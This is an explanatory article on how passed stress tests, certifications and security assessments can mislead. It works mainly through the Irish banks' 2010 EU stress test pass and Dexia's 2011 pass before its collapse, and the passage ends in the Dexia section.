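# Passed stress tests and certifications that preceded failures: banks, the Boeing 737 MAX and computer security

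## What does a passed test tell us, and what does it permit?

Banks, aircraft designs and computer systems go through stress tests, certification and security assessments before other people rely on them. Some well-known failures came soon after a pass. Two Irish banks passed a European stress test in July 2010 and needed rescue by November. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next test in July 2011 and collapsed in October. The US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Intruders have broken into companies weeks after a clean security assessment. Developers of AI models now run safety evaluations before a release, so what a pass is worth matters to them too.

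### Four kinds of test

A bank stress test calculates how much capital each bank would have left after an economic shock chosen by supervisors, typically a recession. According to *Questions & Answers 2010 EU-wide stress testing exercise*, a guide from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, the European Central Bank developed the 2010 scenario and a committee of European supervisors, CEBS, coordinated the work. Each national supervisor then ran the exercise with its own banks and confirmed their results. The banks did much of the arithmetic themselves. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) describes the European method as "bottom-up", meaning that the authorities set the shock and each bank uses its own models to estimate what the shock would cost it. In the United States, Britain and Japan, the supervisor makes that estimate. CEBS's successor, the European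 Banking Authority (EBA), has since moved partway towards that approach. For the test reported in the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025), banks supplied starting figures for their interest income and fixed formulas calculated the rest.

A bank does not need a pass to stay open. In 2010, a bank that fell below the benchmark had to agree a plan with its supervisor to repair the weakness, so a pass mainly spared it from having to agree such a plan. The 2025 test had no pass mark. Supervisors use its results when they discuss a bank's capital and its planned payouts to shareholders, according to *The EBA publishes the results of its 2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025). A good result may therefore help a bank pay money out to its shareholders.

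A type certificate is a regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets the safety rules. In the United States, the manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides which rules apply to the design, including special conditions and exemptions. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance, supplies the engineering data and safety assessments, and conducts the ground and flight tests. The FAA reviews the plans, inspects prototypes and oversees the flights, according to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issue of type certificate*, an applicant is entitled to the certificate if its design, test reports and computations show compliance and the FAA examines the design and finds it acceptable. Federal law, as reproduced by OpenJurist, also requires the applicant to certify that its own data show compliance.

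This pass has legal force, but it approves only a design. The manufacturer needs a separate production approval, and an aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before anyone may operate it. The textbook *Airworthiness* draws this distinction at the start of its chapter on the subject.

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. In one of the definitions that the US standards institute NIST collects under *penetration testing*, the assessors are "typically working under specific constraints". These constraints determine which machines the testers may attack, which techniques they may use, and how much they know about the system beforehand. The organisation under test is often also the client. In the British government's CHECK scheme, for example, it contracts with the testing company, according to the National Cyber Security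 Centre (NCSC)'s *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide*. A clean result from a well-scoped test gives confidence that the tested components had no common or publicly known vulnerabilities at the time, according to guidance on the Cybertzar website. The result doesn't formally authorise anything, but a manager may treat it as a reason to launch a product or put off a repair.

A compliance audit compares a firm's controls with a written list of requirements, in this case PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year must have a qualified assessor examine them annually, according to *PCI Report on Compliance (RoC)*, a guide from the security vendor Exabeam. The firm supplies the evidence. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Is sampling allowed in PCI DSS v4.x?* lets the assessor check either everything or a representative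 sample. The Council's *What is the completion date for PCI DSS assessments* defines the end of an assessment as the day the assessor's company and the firm agree on the final text. Assessors do not send the report to the Council; they follow the card companies' procedures, as the PCI Security Standards Council (2012) confirmed. A pass meets the yearly requirement to validate compliance, but an intruder may attack something the list does not cover.

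### Capital, liquidity and a bank that cannot pay

Understanding the two banking cases requires distinguishing capital from liquidity. Capital is the value of everything a bank owns minus everything it owes, and liquidity is how easily the bank can turn what it owns into cash to meet its near-term obligations (Federal Reserve, *What is the difference between a bank's liquidity and its capital?*, 2013). Farag, Harland and Nixon explain in *Bank capital and liquidity* that capital is a source of funding, rather than the money in a vault that people often picture. It is the funding a bank does not have to repay, so losses can reduce it without any creditor going unpaid.

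Take an invented bank, with all figures in billions of euros.

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 4 | Household deposits | 40 |
| Government bonds | 6 | Loans from other institutions, due this week | 25 |
| Mortgages | 60 | Long-term bonds | 29 |
| Business loans | 30 | Capital | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

The bank owns 100 and owes 94, so it is solvent. To judge whether its capital of 6 is enough, supervisors count each asset at a fraction that reflects its supposed riskiness. Suppose that cash and government bonds count for nothing, mortgages for half and business loans in full. The bank's risk-weighted assets are then 30 + 30 = 60, and its capital ratio is 6/60, or 10%. The Tier 1 ratio in the 2010 test is calculated the same way, using a legal definition of capital. Core Tier 1, which the 2011 test used, counts only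 the highest-quality part of that capital. The weights are judgements too. Because government bonds have a weight of zero, the bank could swap its cash for them without changing its ratio.

In a small stress test, business loans worth 2 go bad. Capital drops to 4 and risk-weighted assets to 58, so the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets drops to 6.9%. The benchmark in 2010 was 6%, so the bank passes.

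If the loans instead stay healthy but the institutions that lent the 25 refuse to renew, the bank can repay 10 by using its cash and selling its government bonds. It is still 15 short, and its mortgage customers don't have to repay early, so it defaults with all 6 of its capital intact. Farag and colleagues call this "cash-flow insolvent", as distinct from "balance sheet insolvent", where debts exceed assets.

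The two conditions affect each other. If the bank sells loans in a hurry at 20% below their book value, it must sell 18.75 worth to raise the missing 15, and the loss of 3.75 reduces its capital to 2.25. At a discount of about 29%, the loss uses up all the capital. Doubts about a bank's capital can also make its creditors withdraw their money. A test can compute the capital ratio precisely and still miss these effects, and the 2010 test did not directly examine liquidity, according to the MFSA guide.

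### What a pass does to the odds

A false pass occurs when something unsafe passes a test. How often this happens depends largely on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of unsafe cases it catches.

If 100 of 1,000 cases are unsafe, and a test catches 60% of the unsafe cases and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones, then 40 unsafe cases and 855 safe ones pass. About 4.5% of the cases that pass are therefore unsafe, compared with 10% of all cases. The test is useful, but because some unsafe cases still pass, one failure after a pass doesn't prove that the test is bad.

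If the test instead catches only 20% of the unsafe cases, 80 of them pass alongside the same 855 safe ones, and about 8.6% of the passes are false. That is barely better than the 10% anyone could have assumed without testing. Yet the overall pass rate rises only from 89.5% to 93.5%, so an outsider who sees a long list of passes and a few failures would struggle to tell the useful test from the nearly useless one.

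In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are unsafe, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of safe cases that wrongly fail, then

P(unsafe, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If *s* equals *f*, the test fails safe and unsafe cases equally often, so the result is *p* and a pass carries no information. The result also depends on the share of cases that are unsafe. If that share is 40%, as might happen among banks in a financial crisis, the better test still has 60% sensitivity, but about 22% of its passes are false.

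A single figure for sensitivity can hide a coverage gap, which is a danger that the test doesn't examine. Suppose that two-thirds of the unsafe cases have a fault that the test catches nine times in ten, and the other third have a fault that it never catches. Average sensitivity is still 60%, but about 33 of the 40 false passes in the first example now come from the fault that the test can't detect. Even a perfect search for the other fault would remove only about seven.

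False assurance is having more confidence after a pass than the result justifies. For example, a manager has false assurance if they hear "passed" and plan for a 1% risk when the risk is 4.5%. A failure after a pass does not prove false assurance, because a manager who planned for 4.5% may have been unlucky. CEBS warned in 2010 that its results gave no reason for complacency, and the EBA also warned against complacency in 2025. Such warnings are sensible, but they do not give readers a risk estimate to use instead of the pass.

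What people believe after a pass may or may not change what they do. A licensing effect occurs when someone takes a riskier action or drops a precaution because of a pass. For example, a bank might pay a larger dividend, or a firm might postpone a security repair. Some of this is the purpose of testing, since regulators certify aircraft so that people can fly them. But if the added risk exceeds the risk that the test removed, people are less safe than they would have been without the test.

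### How a pass can mislead

There are five main ways, and a single failure can involve several of them.

The test may not have covered the danger. The 2010 bank stress test left out liquidity, for example, and the European Court of Auditors found that the 2018 test still did. The choice of whom to test can also leave a gap. The EBA selected banks by size in 2018, and the sample of 48 included none from the five countries where about a tenth of loans were in serious arrears, so the test could not show much about the weakest banking systems. In computer security, the equivalent gap is a server that the owner left off the list of permitted targets.

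The threshold or the scenario may have been too mild. The auditors report that some national authorities argued for smaller falls in output in their own countries when the 2018 scenario was being designed. In the final scenario, the shock to Sweden's economy was more than twice as large as the shock to Italy's, and weaker economies often received gentler shocks. A bank could therefore do well because the scenario put little stress on it. The EBA describes its 2025 scenario, in which EU output falls by 6.3% over three years, as more severe than the global financial crisis. A harsher test detects more of the weak banks, but more sound banks fail it too, so a supervisor cannot keep increasing the severity.

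In all four kinds of test, the tested party may have supplied or withheld the decisive information, because a bank knows its loans and a manufacturer knows its aircraft better than any outsider does. The usual remedy is independent checking, which requires money and staff. In 2018 the EBA relied entirely on other supervisors to verify the banks' calculations and took part in no on-site inspections. The auditors said those calculations were, to some extent, a "black box" for the EBA. The result can be wrong even if nobody lied, since an honest omission affects it in the same way as a deliberate one.

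A pass may depend on steps not yet completed or on outside help. In the 2011 stress test, banks could count capital that they had arranged by the end of April but did not yet have in place, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Box A* (2011). In 2010, 38 of the 91 tested banks were relying on government support, and CEBS acknowledged that this accounted for part of the reassuring overall result. People tend to leave out such conditions when they repeat the headline.

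Finally, the system or the world may have changed after the test. The July 2010 results used balance sheets from the end of 2009. The 2025 test assumes that each bank's balance sheet keeps its composition for three years. This assumption makes banks easier to compare, but it is unlikely to be true of any of them. The guidance on Cybertzar describes a penetration test result as a snapshot of the systems on the day. A clean report therefore does not cover a server connected the next morning.

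## Why did Irish banks pass in July 2010 and need rescue by November?

Before the crash of 2008, Irish banks lent heavily to property developers, and many of those loans later went bad. The Irish state guaranteed most of what the banks owed and set up the National Asset Management Agency (NAMA) to buy their large property loans at a discount, known as a haircut. At a haircut of 40%, a bank receives €60 for a €100 loan and loses the rest. In the summer of 2010, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland were partway through these transfers, so nobody yet knew the full loss.

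The Irish supervisor had tested Bank of Ireland and AIB in March 2010 in its Prudential Capital Assessment Review (PCAR), which estimated losses over the three years to 2012. It required a Core Tier 1 ratio of 8% in expected conditions and 4% under stress. Bank of Ireland had until the end of December to find €2.66bn of new equity, and it raised €2.94bn in June, according to its *CEBS Stress Test Results* (2010). AIB had to find €7.4bn, also by the end of December. AIB's *CEBS Stress Test* (2010) shows that in July it planned to do so through share issues and asset sales but did not yet have the money.

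### The European test, step by step

Supervisors chose banks for the July 2010 EU stress test by starting with the largest in each country and working down until they had covered at least half of the national banking system's assets, according to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010). The resulting 91 banks held 65% of the EU's banking assets. In Ireland, supervisors stopped after AIB and Bank of Ireland, which together held nearly 53% of domestic retail banking assets, as The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests* reported. This left out Anglo Irish Bank, Irish Nationwide, EBS and Irish Life & Permanent. Anglo, a property lender that the state had nationalised in January 2009, was in far worse condition than either tested bank.

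The test started with each bank's balance sheet from the end of 2009 and projected it through 2010 and 2011. In the benchmark scenario, the euro area economy grew by 0.7% in 2010 and 1.5% in 2011. In the adverse scenario, it shrank by 0.2% and then 0.6%, while Ireland's economy shrank by 2.1% and then grew by 1.0%. These falls were much smaller than those of 2009, when output fell by 4.1% in the euro area and 7.1% in Ireland. CEBS considered the adverse scenario severe enough because it came on top of that slump. That is a fair point, since a second, smaller fall can do a lot of damage to banks that have already used up part of their capital.

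For estimating loan losses in a recession, the European Central Bank (ECB) supplied reference figures for the probability that a borrower defaults and the share of the loan that the bank then loses. The Irish default probabilities rose surprisingly little. Between the end of 2009 and the end of the adverse scenario, the probability for companies rose by 22% in Ireland, against 61% in the euro area as a whole. For home loans it rose by less than 4%, against 21%. These increases are relative to a starting level that was probably already high in Ireland, so a small increase could still mean heavy losses. The Irish supervisor also imposed higher loss rates of its own on property loans. But with increases this small, the result depended mostly on whether the banks and their supervisor had judged the loans correctly at the start.

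CEBS then added a fall in government bond prices, in response to that spring's sovereign debt crisis. It marked Greek bonds down by 23.1% and Irish ones by 12.8%. The markdown applied only to the trading book, which contains bonds a bank holds to sell, and not to the banking book, which contains bonds it keeps for the long term. A bond held to maturity pays back in full unless the government defaults, and CEBS excluded default. The ECB's vice-president, Vítor Constâncio, said that considering a default would have been "self-contradictory", according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. AIB held €4.1bn of Irish government debt and Bank of Ireland €1.2bn, all of it in the banking book, so neither bank took a markdown on it, although the scenario's higher interest rates did increase their loan losses. The banking book exemption also mattered a good deal for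 Dexia a year later.

A bank passed if its Tier 1 ratio was still at least 6% at the end of 2011, compared with a legal minimum of 4%. In the test, the 91 banks lost €566bn over two years, but their income before loan losses was €508bn, enough to offset about nine-tenths of those losses. Their combined ratio fell only from 10.3% to 9.2%, and government capital accounted for about 1.2 percentage points of that ratio. Seven banks failed, with a joint shortfall of €3.5bn. They were the German property lender Hypo Real Estate, the Greek bank ATEbank and five Spanish savings banks, according to RTÉ's *AIB & BoI pass European stress tests*. The test left out liquidity, so a bank could pass without showing that it could keep borrowing.

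### How the two banks passed

The two Irish banks published their own results on 23 July.

| | AIB | Bank of Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital, end of 2009 | €8.5bn | €9.6bn |
| Tier 1 ratio, end of 2009 | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| Loan losses over two years, adverse scenario | €9.8bn | €6.8bn |
| Income before loan losses, same period | €0.9bn | €2.5bn |
| Tier 1 ratio after the adverse scenario | 7.2% | 7.6% |
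| Tier 1 ratio after the government-bond shock | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| Surplus over the 6% threshold | €352m | €933m |

AIB's capital ratio was higher after the test's adverse scenario than before it, because its capital fell by 38% while its risk-weighted assets fell by 39%, from €121.6bn to €73.8bn. CEBS let banks count share issues and asset sales that they had announced before 1 July, and AIB was planning to sell foreign businesses and transfer loans to NAMA. These plans probably explain much of the fall in risk-weighted assets, although the starting figure also included a regulatory adjustment. If AIB's risk-weighted assets had stayed at €121.6bn, the same capital would have given a ratio of 4.4%.

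In the adverse scenario, AIB started with €8.5bn of capital, lost €9.8bn on loans and earned €0.9bn, which would leave it about €0.4bn below zero. But its published Tier 1 capital after the scenario was €5.3bn. Tax and profits from asset sales may explain some of that €5.7bn gap, but most of it most likely came from the capital AIB had promised to raise. RTÉ reported the same day that AIB's pass assumed its €7.4bn plan would succeed. The supervisor's announcement, in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Press Releases July* (2010), described that plan as due by December and underwritten by the Irish government. In effect, AIB passed because the state had promised to supply any capital that investors did not.

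Even with that promise, AIB passed by a thin margin. Its surplus would have disappeared if its loan losses had been 4% higher than estimated, or if CEBS had applied its 12.8% markdown to the Irish government bonds in AIB's banking book, which would have cost about €530m before tax. Bank of Ireland had already raised its new equity, and its surplus, equal to nearly 14% of its loan losses, would have survived either change. Still, both Irish banks ranked below all 26 major cross-border groups in the test, the weakest of which finished at 7.4%.

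Irish officials had expected the passes. A week before the results, the central bank's governor, Patrick Honohan, said Ireland had already tested the two banks against more severe loan losses than the European exercise used, according to ForexLive's *Says Ireland Budget Deficit Efforts "Broadly On Track"*. This reassurance also implies that the European test added little on loan losses, because the supervisor already had its own estimates. After the results came out, the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, said they "vindicate" the capital levels set in March and that the banks could now withstand a variety of shocks. Michael Noonan of the opposition also welcomed the pass, but said the banks had reached it only at "enormous risk to taxpayers".

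### From July to the rescue

The first revision came on 30 September, when the central bank told AIB to raise another €3bn by the end of the year, on top of the €7.4bn. By then NAMA had taken a second group of loans and, at Lenihan's request, estimated the haircuts on the rest. AIB's haircuts were higher than the March review had assumed. The central bank found that Bank of Ireland already had enough capital. AIB's extra losses came from large property loans. Household mortgage arrears at the end of September pointed to losses below even the base case of the March review, according to the Central Bank of Ireland.

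On the same day, the central bank estimated that Anglo would need €29.3bn of capital, with a further €5bn possible under stress. The government had already paid in €23bn by the end of August. NAMA had bought Anglo's first €16bn of loans at an average discount of 58% and expected a 67% discount on the rest. Anglo, which had not been stress tested, needed more than eight times the combined shortfall that CEBS had found in the seven banks that failed.

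The Irish state had to provide this money, which hurt its own credit. Capital for Anglo added directly to the government deficit, and Honohan acknowledged in September that the new costs meant a higher ratio of public debt to national income. Larger bank losses therefore meant larger public debts and more reason to doubt the state. Because the state had guaranteed the banks' debts and underwritten AIB's new capital, doubts about the state were also a reason to doubt the banks. A stress test that examines one bank at a time and assumes government support cannot capture this feedback.

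Over the autumn, depositors and other lenders withdrew money from the Irish banks, which borrowed from central banks to replace it. These lenders had good reason to worry about losses, unlike the lenders to the invented bank in the previous section, so the Irish banks were short of cash while their solvency was also in doubt. On 21 November the government asked for outside help, and Honohan said the banking system retained the support of the European institutions. A week later Ireland agreed a programme with the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that set aside up to €35bn for the banks.

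The central bank raised its capital requirements as part of the programme. AIB, Bank of Ireland and EBS had to reach a Core Tier 1 ratio of at least 12% by the end of February 2011, and Irish Life & Permanent by the end of May. After that, none of them could fall below 10.5%. AIB now had €9.8bn still to raise, of which €4.5bn was left over from the requirements set in March and September. Bank of Ireland had €2.2bn to raise, although the central bank had cleared it only two months earlier. This gap could have arisen without any new loss, because raising the target from 8% to 12% on risk-weighted assets of about €86bn, the stressed figure from July, would by itself require about €3.5bn.

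### The second look, in March 2011

The central bank tested the four banks again in early 2011 and announced the results at the end of March. It found that they needed €24bn, according to ForexLive's *New Capital Injections To Give State Majority Stake In All Top Banks*. AIB needed €13.3bn, Bank of Ireland €5.2bn, Irish Life & Permanent €4.0bn and EBS €1.5bn. Analysts had expected a total of €18bn to €23bn.

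The most important change was that outsiders would review the loans, whereas the European test of 2010 had relied on the banks and their supervisors. The plan published in November required an independent third party to review the quality of the banks' assets in detail, and another outside review of the data the banks submitted. The central bank also added a separate liquidity assessment, with funding targets for each bank.

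The pass mark was also higher. The four banks had to keep a Core Tier 1 ratio of 10.5% in the base case and 6% under stress, plus a protective buffer. Each bank had to bring its loans down to 122.5% of its deposits, which meant selling assets, possibly at a loss.

The difference between July's surplus and March's €24bn therefore does not measure the European test's error. Some of the €24bn was needed to meet a higher standard and to shrink the banks. Some of it also overlapped with the €13.2bn that the central bank had demanded from the same four banks in November, much of which they had still not received. The rest covered additional losses that outsiders found when they reviewed the loans, but the total does not show how large those losses were.

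The Irish banks took another European test in July 2011. Their combined stressed Core Tier 1 ratio was −0.1% before new capital, meaning that the losses would have consumed all their Core Tier 1 capital. With the new capital it was 9.8%. The European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EBA EU-wide stress test* confirms that AIB's reported outcome included capital measures up to the end of April. Bank of Ireland (2011) announced a stressed ratio of 7.1%, the same as in 2010 but on the stricter Core Tier 1 measure, and said the result confirmed that its capital-raising proposals were adequate.

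The Irish banks again passed with capital that they were still raising. The second pass deserves more trust because an outside review had helped to determine how much capital they needed, and the EU–IMF programme had set aside money to provide it. In July 2010, AIB had relied on a promise from the Irish state, which needed a rescue itself four months later.

### How much could anyone have known in July?

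Some people doubted the test at once. Win Thin, a currency strategist at Brown Brothers Harriman, called it "too lenient" and said "everybody's getting A's". After the rescue, Nick Parsons of National Australia Bank questioned the ratios of 6.5% for AIB and 7.1% for Bank of Ireland. In the same Mail & Guardian report, Ian Gordon of Exane BNP Paribas defended the tests as a valuable snapshot of each bank at the time. For instance, analysts had learned how much government debt the banks held, which had been hard to find out before.

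CEBS could cite its caveats about complacency and government support, and its statement that the results were not forecasts. These warnings were accurate, but they applied to all 91 banks, so they didn't help anyone identify the one whose new capital had not arrived.

Changes in conditions after July partly explain why the banks passed and then needed rescue. Lenders lost confidence in Ireland over the autumn, and a test of capital could not have predicted when. NAMA did not finish estimating the haircuts until September. But the banks' losses came from loans they had made years earlier, which were already on their books at the end of 2009 and were worth less than the banks said even without a further downturn. The recession in the adverse scenario did not bring the banks down, since Irish output fell less in 2010 than the scenario had assumed.

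Several of the weaknesses were public on the day of the results. AIB's announcement showed that it needed €7.4bn by December and that its surplus under stress was €352m. The central bank's short statement named the government as underwriter. Anglo was not on CEBS's published list of the banks in its sample, although the government was already putting billions into it. A careful reader could have concluded that two passes gave little information about the Irish banking system or the finances of the state behind it, but could not have predicted €29.3bn from these disclosures.

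The true state of the property loans was harder to see. Outside reviewers could have uncovered it in July 2010 by examining the loans, as they did the following spring, but nobody had done so. CEBS had little time to insist on such a review, because it began with the 26 major cross-border groups and decided only in June to add other banks, including AIB and Bank of Ireland. Their part of the exercise took less than two months. The Irish supervisor had more time, because it had started its own review before March. That review assumed higher loan losses than the European test but was still too optimistic about AIB. It applied the haircuts on NAMA's first group of loans to all the later ones, and a more severe scenario could not make up for overestimating what the loans were worth at the start.

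AIB's pass was false, and this could have been seen at the time, because its own stressed figures left it with roughly no capital once money it had not yet raised was excluded. Bank of Ireland's pass is harder to judge. It had raised its capital before the test, and the central bank cleared it again in September after seeing the higher haircuts. Its later capital needs of €2.2bn and €5.2bn reflect some mixture of stricter rules, a smaller loan book and losses that the July test had missed. It plainly could not survive the loss of funding across the Irish banking system without help, and the July test had not examined that risk.

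## Why did Dexia pass in July 2011 and collapse in October?

Dexia lent mainly to towns, regions and other public bodies, and also ran retail banks in Belgium, Luxembourg and Turkey. Many of its loans lasted for decades, but it borrowed much of the money on the markets for short periods and had to keep renewing those debts. Lenders pulled back after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue Dexia. In return, the European Commission made it shrink. By June 2011 Dexia had cut its short-term funding need from €260bn to €96bn, according to *Dexia* (2013), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes. The remaining need was still more than five times the capital with which Dexia entered the stress test.

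### The test of July 2011

The European Banking Authority published its stress test results on 15 July. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) covers 90 banks. To pass, each had to keep a Core Tier 1 ratio of at least 5% to the end of 2012 in a scenario where economic output fell four percentage points below forecast. This threshold was about as strict as the 6% used in 2010, because the earlier test measured Tier 1 capital, which includes weaker kinds of capital. Across the 2011 sample, Tier 1 capital was 17% larger than Core Tier 1, so 6% on the old measure was equivalent to about 5.1% on the new one.

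The banks again did the calculations, starting from their end-2010 balance sheets. EBA staff and experts from national supervisors challenged the figures over three rounds of submissions, and some results changed materially. But the EBA relied on the banks and their home supervisors for information about the quality of the loans and the output of the banks' models.

Eight banks failed, with a joint shortfall of €2.5bn, and 16 more finished between 5% and 6%. On the end-2010 figures alone, 20 banks would have failed, with a shortfall of €26.8bn. The difference came from about €50bn of capital that banks raised or firmly arranged between January and April. Counting this capital gave banks a reason to raise money early, which is a benefit of testing, but it also means that the headline number reflects their preparation for the test.

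Dexia did not need that allowance. Its ratio fell from 12.1% to 10.4%, compared with a sample average of 7.7%, and it was one of 18 banks that finished above 10%. Dexia's *Résultat du stress test 2011 à l'échelon de l'Union européenne* (2011) put the surplus over the threshold at €7.9bn and called the test's assumptions very prudent. The 10.4% figure included the effect of asset sales that Dexia had agreed with the Commission but not yet completed. Without them, the ratio would have been 9.3%, and Dexia would still have passed comfortably.

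### The same capital over a larger number

Dexia's published figures allow two calculations, one with risk weights and one without.

| | End of 2010 | End of 2012, adverse scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Core Tier 1 capital | €17.0bn | €15.2bn |
| Risk-weighted assets | €140.8bn | €146.4bn |
| Total assets | €548.1bn | €449.3bn |
| Capital over risk-weighted assets | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| Capital over total assets | 3.1% | 3.4% |

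At the end of 2010 Dexia had about €3 of capital for every €100 of assets, so a 3.1% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped it out. This ratio of capital to assets, which is not weighted for risk, improves in the adverse scenario because the agreed sales shrink the balance sheet by €99bn.

The gap between 12.1% and 3.1% comes from the risk weights. The international Basel rules gave euro area government bonds a weight of zero and, according to the Cour des comptes, local authorities a weight of 20%. A €100 loan to a town therefore added €20 to risk-weighted assets, and the bank needed €1 of capital against it to meet a 5% threshold. The bank needed no capital against €100 of Italian government bonds. Local authorities can raise taxes and have to budget for their repayments. Many lenders also assume the state would help a town in trouble, although experts dispute that assumption.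 When the second version of the Basel rules took effect in 2008, it reduced Dexia's risk-weighted assets by more than €40bn.

An unweighted ratio treats a loan to a city and a loan to a speculative builder alike. Risk weights separate them by the chance of default, and low weights may be accurate on that, but they do not cover what an asset would fetch in a hurried sale. The Cour des comptes thought that a liquidator might have had to sell some of Dexia's financial assets at discounts of up to 50%, even though most were sound. At a 50% discount, selling €34bn of assets would have wiped out all €17.0bn of capital.

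The capital figure also made Dexia look stronger than it was. Bonds that a bank classes as available for sale appear in its accounts at market value, but national supervisors could let a bank ignore falls in their price when it calculated its regulatory capital. This added €9.4bn to Dexia's Core Tier 1 capital at the end of 2010. Without it, Core Tier 1 would have been €7.6bn, or 5.4% of risk-weighted assets. Subtracting the same €9.4bn from the stressed figure gives a ratio of 4.0%, which would have failed the test.

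This treatment relied on the same hold-to-maturity reasoning as the 2010 rule, which applied markdowns only to the trading book. Dexia's disclosures show that only €0.5bn of its €56.2bn net exposure to central and local governments was in the trading book at the end of 2010, so that rule would have exempted more than 99% of it from markdowns. The Cour des comptes says that supervisors knowingly introduced this bias and that it greatly reduced the estimate of Dexia's risk.

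The EBA partly corrected this in 2011 by requiring banks to make provisions for government debt in the banking book too, with default probabilities taken from credit ratings. For the lowest rating short of default, it combined a 36% chance of default with a 40% loss, which gives a provision of about 15%. In the adverse scenario, Dexia's provisions for government debt rose from €3m to €765m, while the trading-book markdown cost it €4m. The new rule therefore produced far larger losses than the old one would have, but the provisions were still only 1.4% of the exposure.

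By June 2011 Dexia held about €21bn of Italian, Greek, Portuguese, Spanish and Irish bonds, more than its entire Core Tier 1 capital. Relative to capital, this was more than at any of the eight other large European banks in the Cour's comparison. The Greek bonds alone could not have caused the collapse. In early 2012 euro area ministers settled on a 53.5% reduction in Greek debt, which would mean a loss of €1.9bn on Dexia's roughly €3.5bn and would lower its capital ratio in the stress test to about 9.1%. The €13bn of Italian bonds was a bigger worry, and lenders did not have to wait for Italy to default before taking their money elsewhere.

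### How Dexia ran out of cash

Dexia's trouble began before the stress test, when Moody's put its credit ratings under review for a downgrade in March 2011. Standard & Poor's issued a similar warning in May. Moody's confirmed its ratings in July, but according to the Cour des comptes the threat of a downgrade had been enough to make lenders withdraw. Over the summer Dexia lost €22bn of unsecured short-term funding, most of it from American lenders.

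Dexia replaced the money with loans secured by bonds. From August, these made up more than 70% of its short-term borrowing. Each new loan tied up bonds that it could have pledged elsewhere. Dexia had not sold more of its government bonds when doubts about them grew, partly because it needed them to borrow from the European Central Bank and partly because a sale would have turned paper losses into real ones.

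Interest-rate swaps also drained Dexia's cash. A bank that lends at a fixed rate for 20 years but borrows at rates that change every few months loses money if rates rise. To protect itself, it can sign a swap with another bank, paying a fixed rate and receiving a variable one. If rates then fall, the swap becomes a liability, and the other bank demands collateral in case its partner fails to pay. The Cour des comptes puts the underlying amounts of Dexia's swaps at more than €1,000bn in one passage and at €605bn in another.

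In July, European leaders announced a new plan for Greece in which they asked private creditors to accept losses but did not say how large. Investors moved into German government bonds, which pushed down long-term interest rates. Each fall of 0.10 percentage points required Dexia to post another €1.2bn of collateral. By early October it had posted more than €46bn, well over twice its Core Tier 1 capital.

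The €46bn of collateral cannot all have built up in the summer of 2011. At €1.2bn per 0.10 points, that amount corresponds to a fall in rates of nearly four percentage points. The sensitivity probably changed over the years, but German ten-year rates had been near 5% in the 2000s, so much of the collateral had most likely built up before July. Dexia (2011) said in its third-quarter statement that it had disclosed the exposure to investors in October 2010, telling them that a one-point move in rates meant about €13bn of collateral.

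By August Dexia was struggling to fund itself from day to day. It used the European Central Bank's overnight facility on 23 August, and its daily funding need reached €15bn to €20bn. The French and Belgian central banks lent it bonds to pledge in place of those that lenders would not accept. From late September the French treasury's debt agency also gave it unsecured overnight loans, which the agency normally made only to its own group of specialist dealers.

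On 3 October Moody's put the ratings under review again and Dexia's shares fell by more than 15%. Between 30 September and 7 October, customers withdrew more than €4bn from its Belgian and Luxembourg banks, about 5% of their deposits. This was much less than the €22bn or the €46bn, but the customers included ordinary savers as well as institutions, and the two governments could not let the withdrawals continue. On 6 October Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of the group's main banks. S&P Global Ratings' *Dexia's Core Banks Downgraded To 'A-/A-2' On Funding Constraints* (2011) attributes the cut to limited access to market funding and rising cash collateral.

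### Why the capital ratio barely noticed

Suppose long-term rates fall by half a percentage point. Dexia must find €6bn in cash, €1.2bn for each tenth of a point. Its swaps are now worth €6bn less, but the fixed-rate loans and bonds they protect are worth about €6bn more, because they pay more than new ones would. If the accounts record both changes, the changes cancel out and capital stays at €17.0bn.

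Dexia has not lost the €6bn of cash either, because it has a claim on the banks that hold the collateral, and they must return the cash if rates go back up. If that claim has a risk weight of 20%, Dexia's risk-weighted assets rise by €1.2bn, to €142.0bn, and its capital ratio falls from 12.1% to 12.0%. A swap rarely matches a loan exactly, and any mismatch affects capital. But even with a perfect match, the bank has to find the cash at once, while the extra value of its loans arrives over the next 20 years as higher interest payments.

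The July test did include higher borrowing costs. In Dexia's results, the average cost of funding rises from 2.07% in 2010 to 4.72% in 2012, which reduces its income and so its capital. But in the calculation, the bank can borrow whatever it needs at the higher rate. In the summer of 2011, many lenders would not lend to Dexia without collateral.

The EBA's scenario also assumed that interest rates would rise, when the danger to Dexia was that they would fall. A rise was a sensible choice for banks that borrow short-term and lend long-term, but it would have brought collateral back to Dexia. A steeper rise would therefore have made this danger look smaller. The EBA could have found it only with a second scenario in which rates fell and a calculation of the cash each bank would then need.

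### The break-up and its cost

In the first week of October, Belgium's prime minister said the state was considering taking over Dexia's Belgian bank, and Luxembourg soon reported a plan to sell Dexia's bank there. France had not wanted to split the group but had little choice once Belgium and Luxembourg acted. At 5.30am on 10 October, Dexia (2011) announced that its board had accepted the Belgian offer and that the three states would guarantee up to €90bn of its borrowing.

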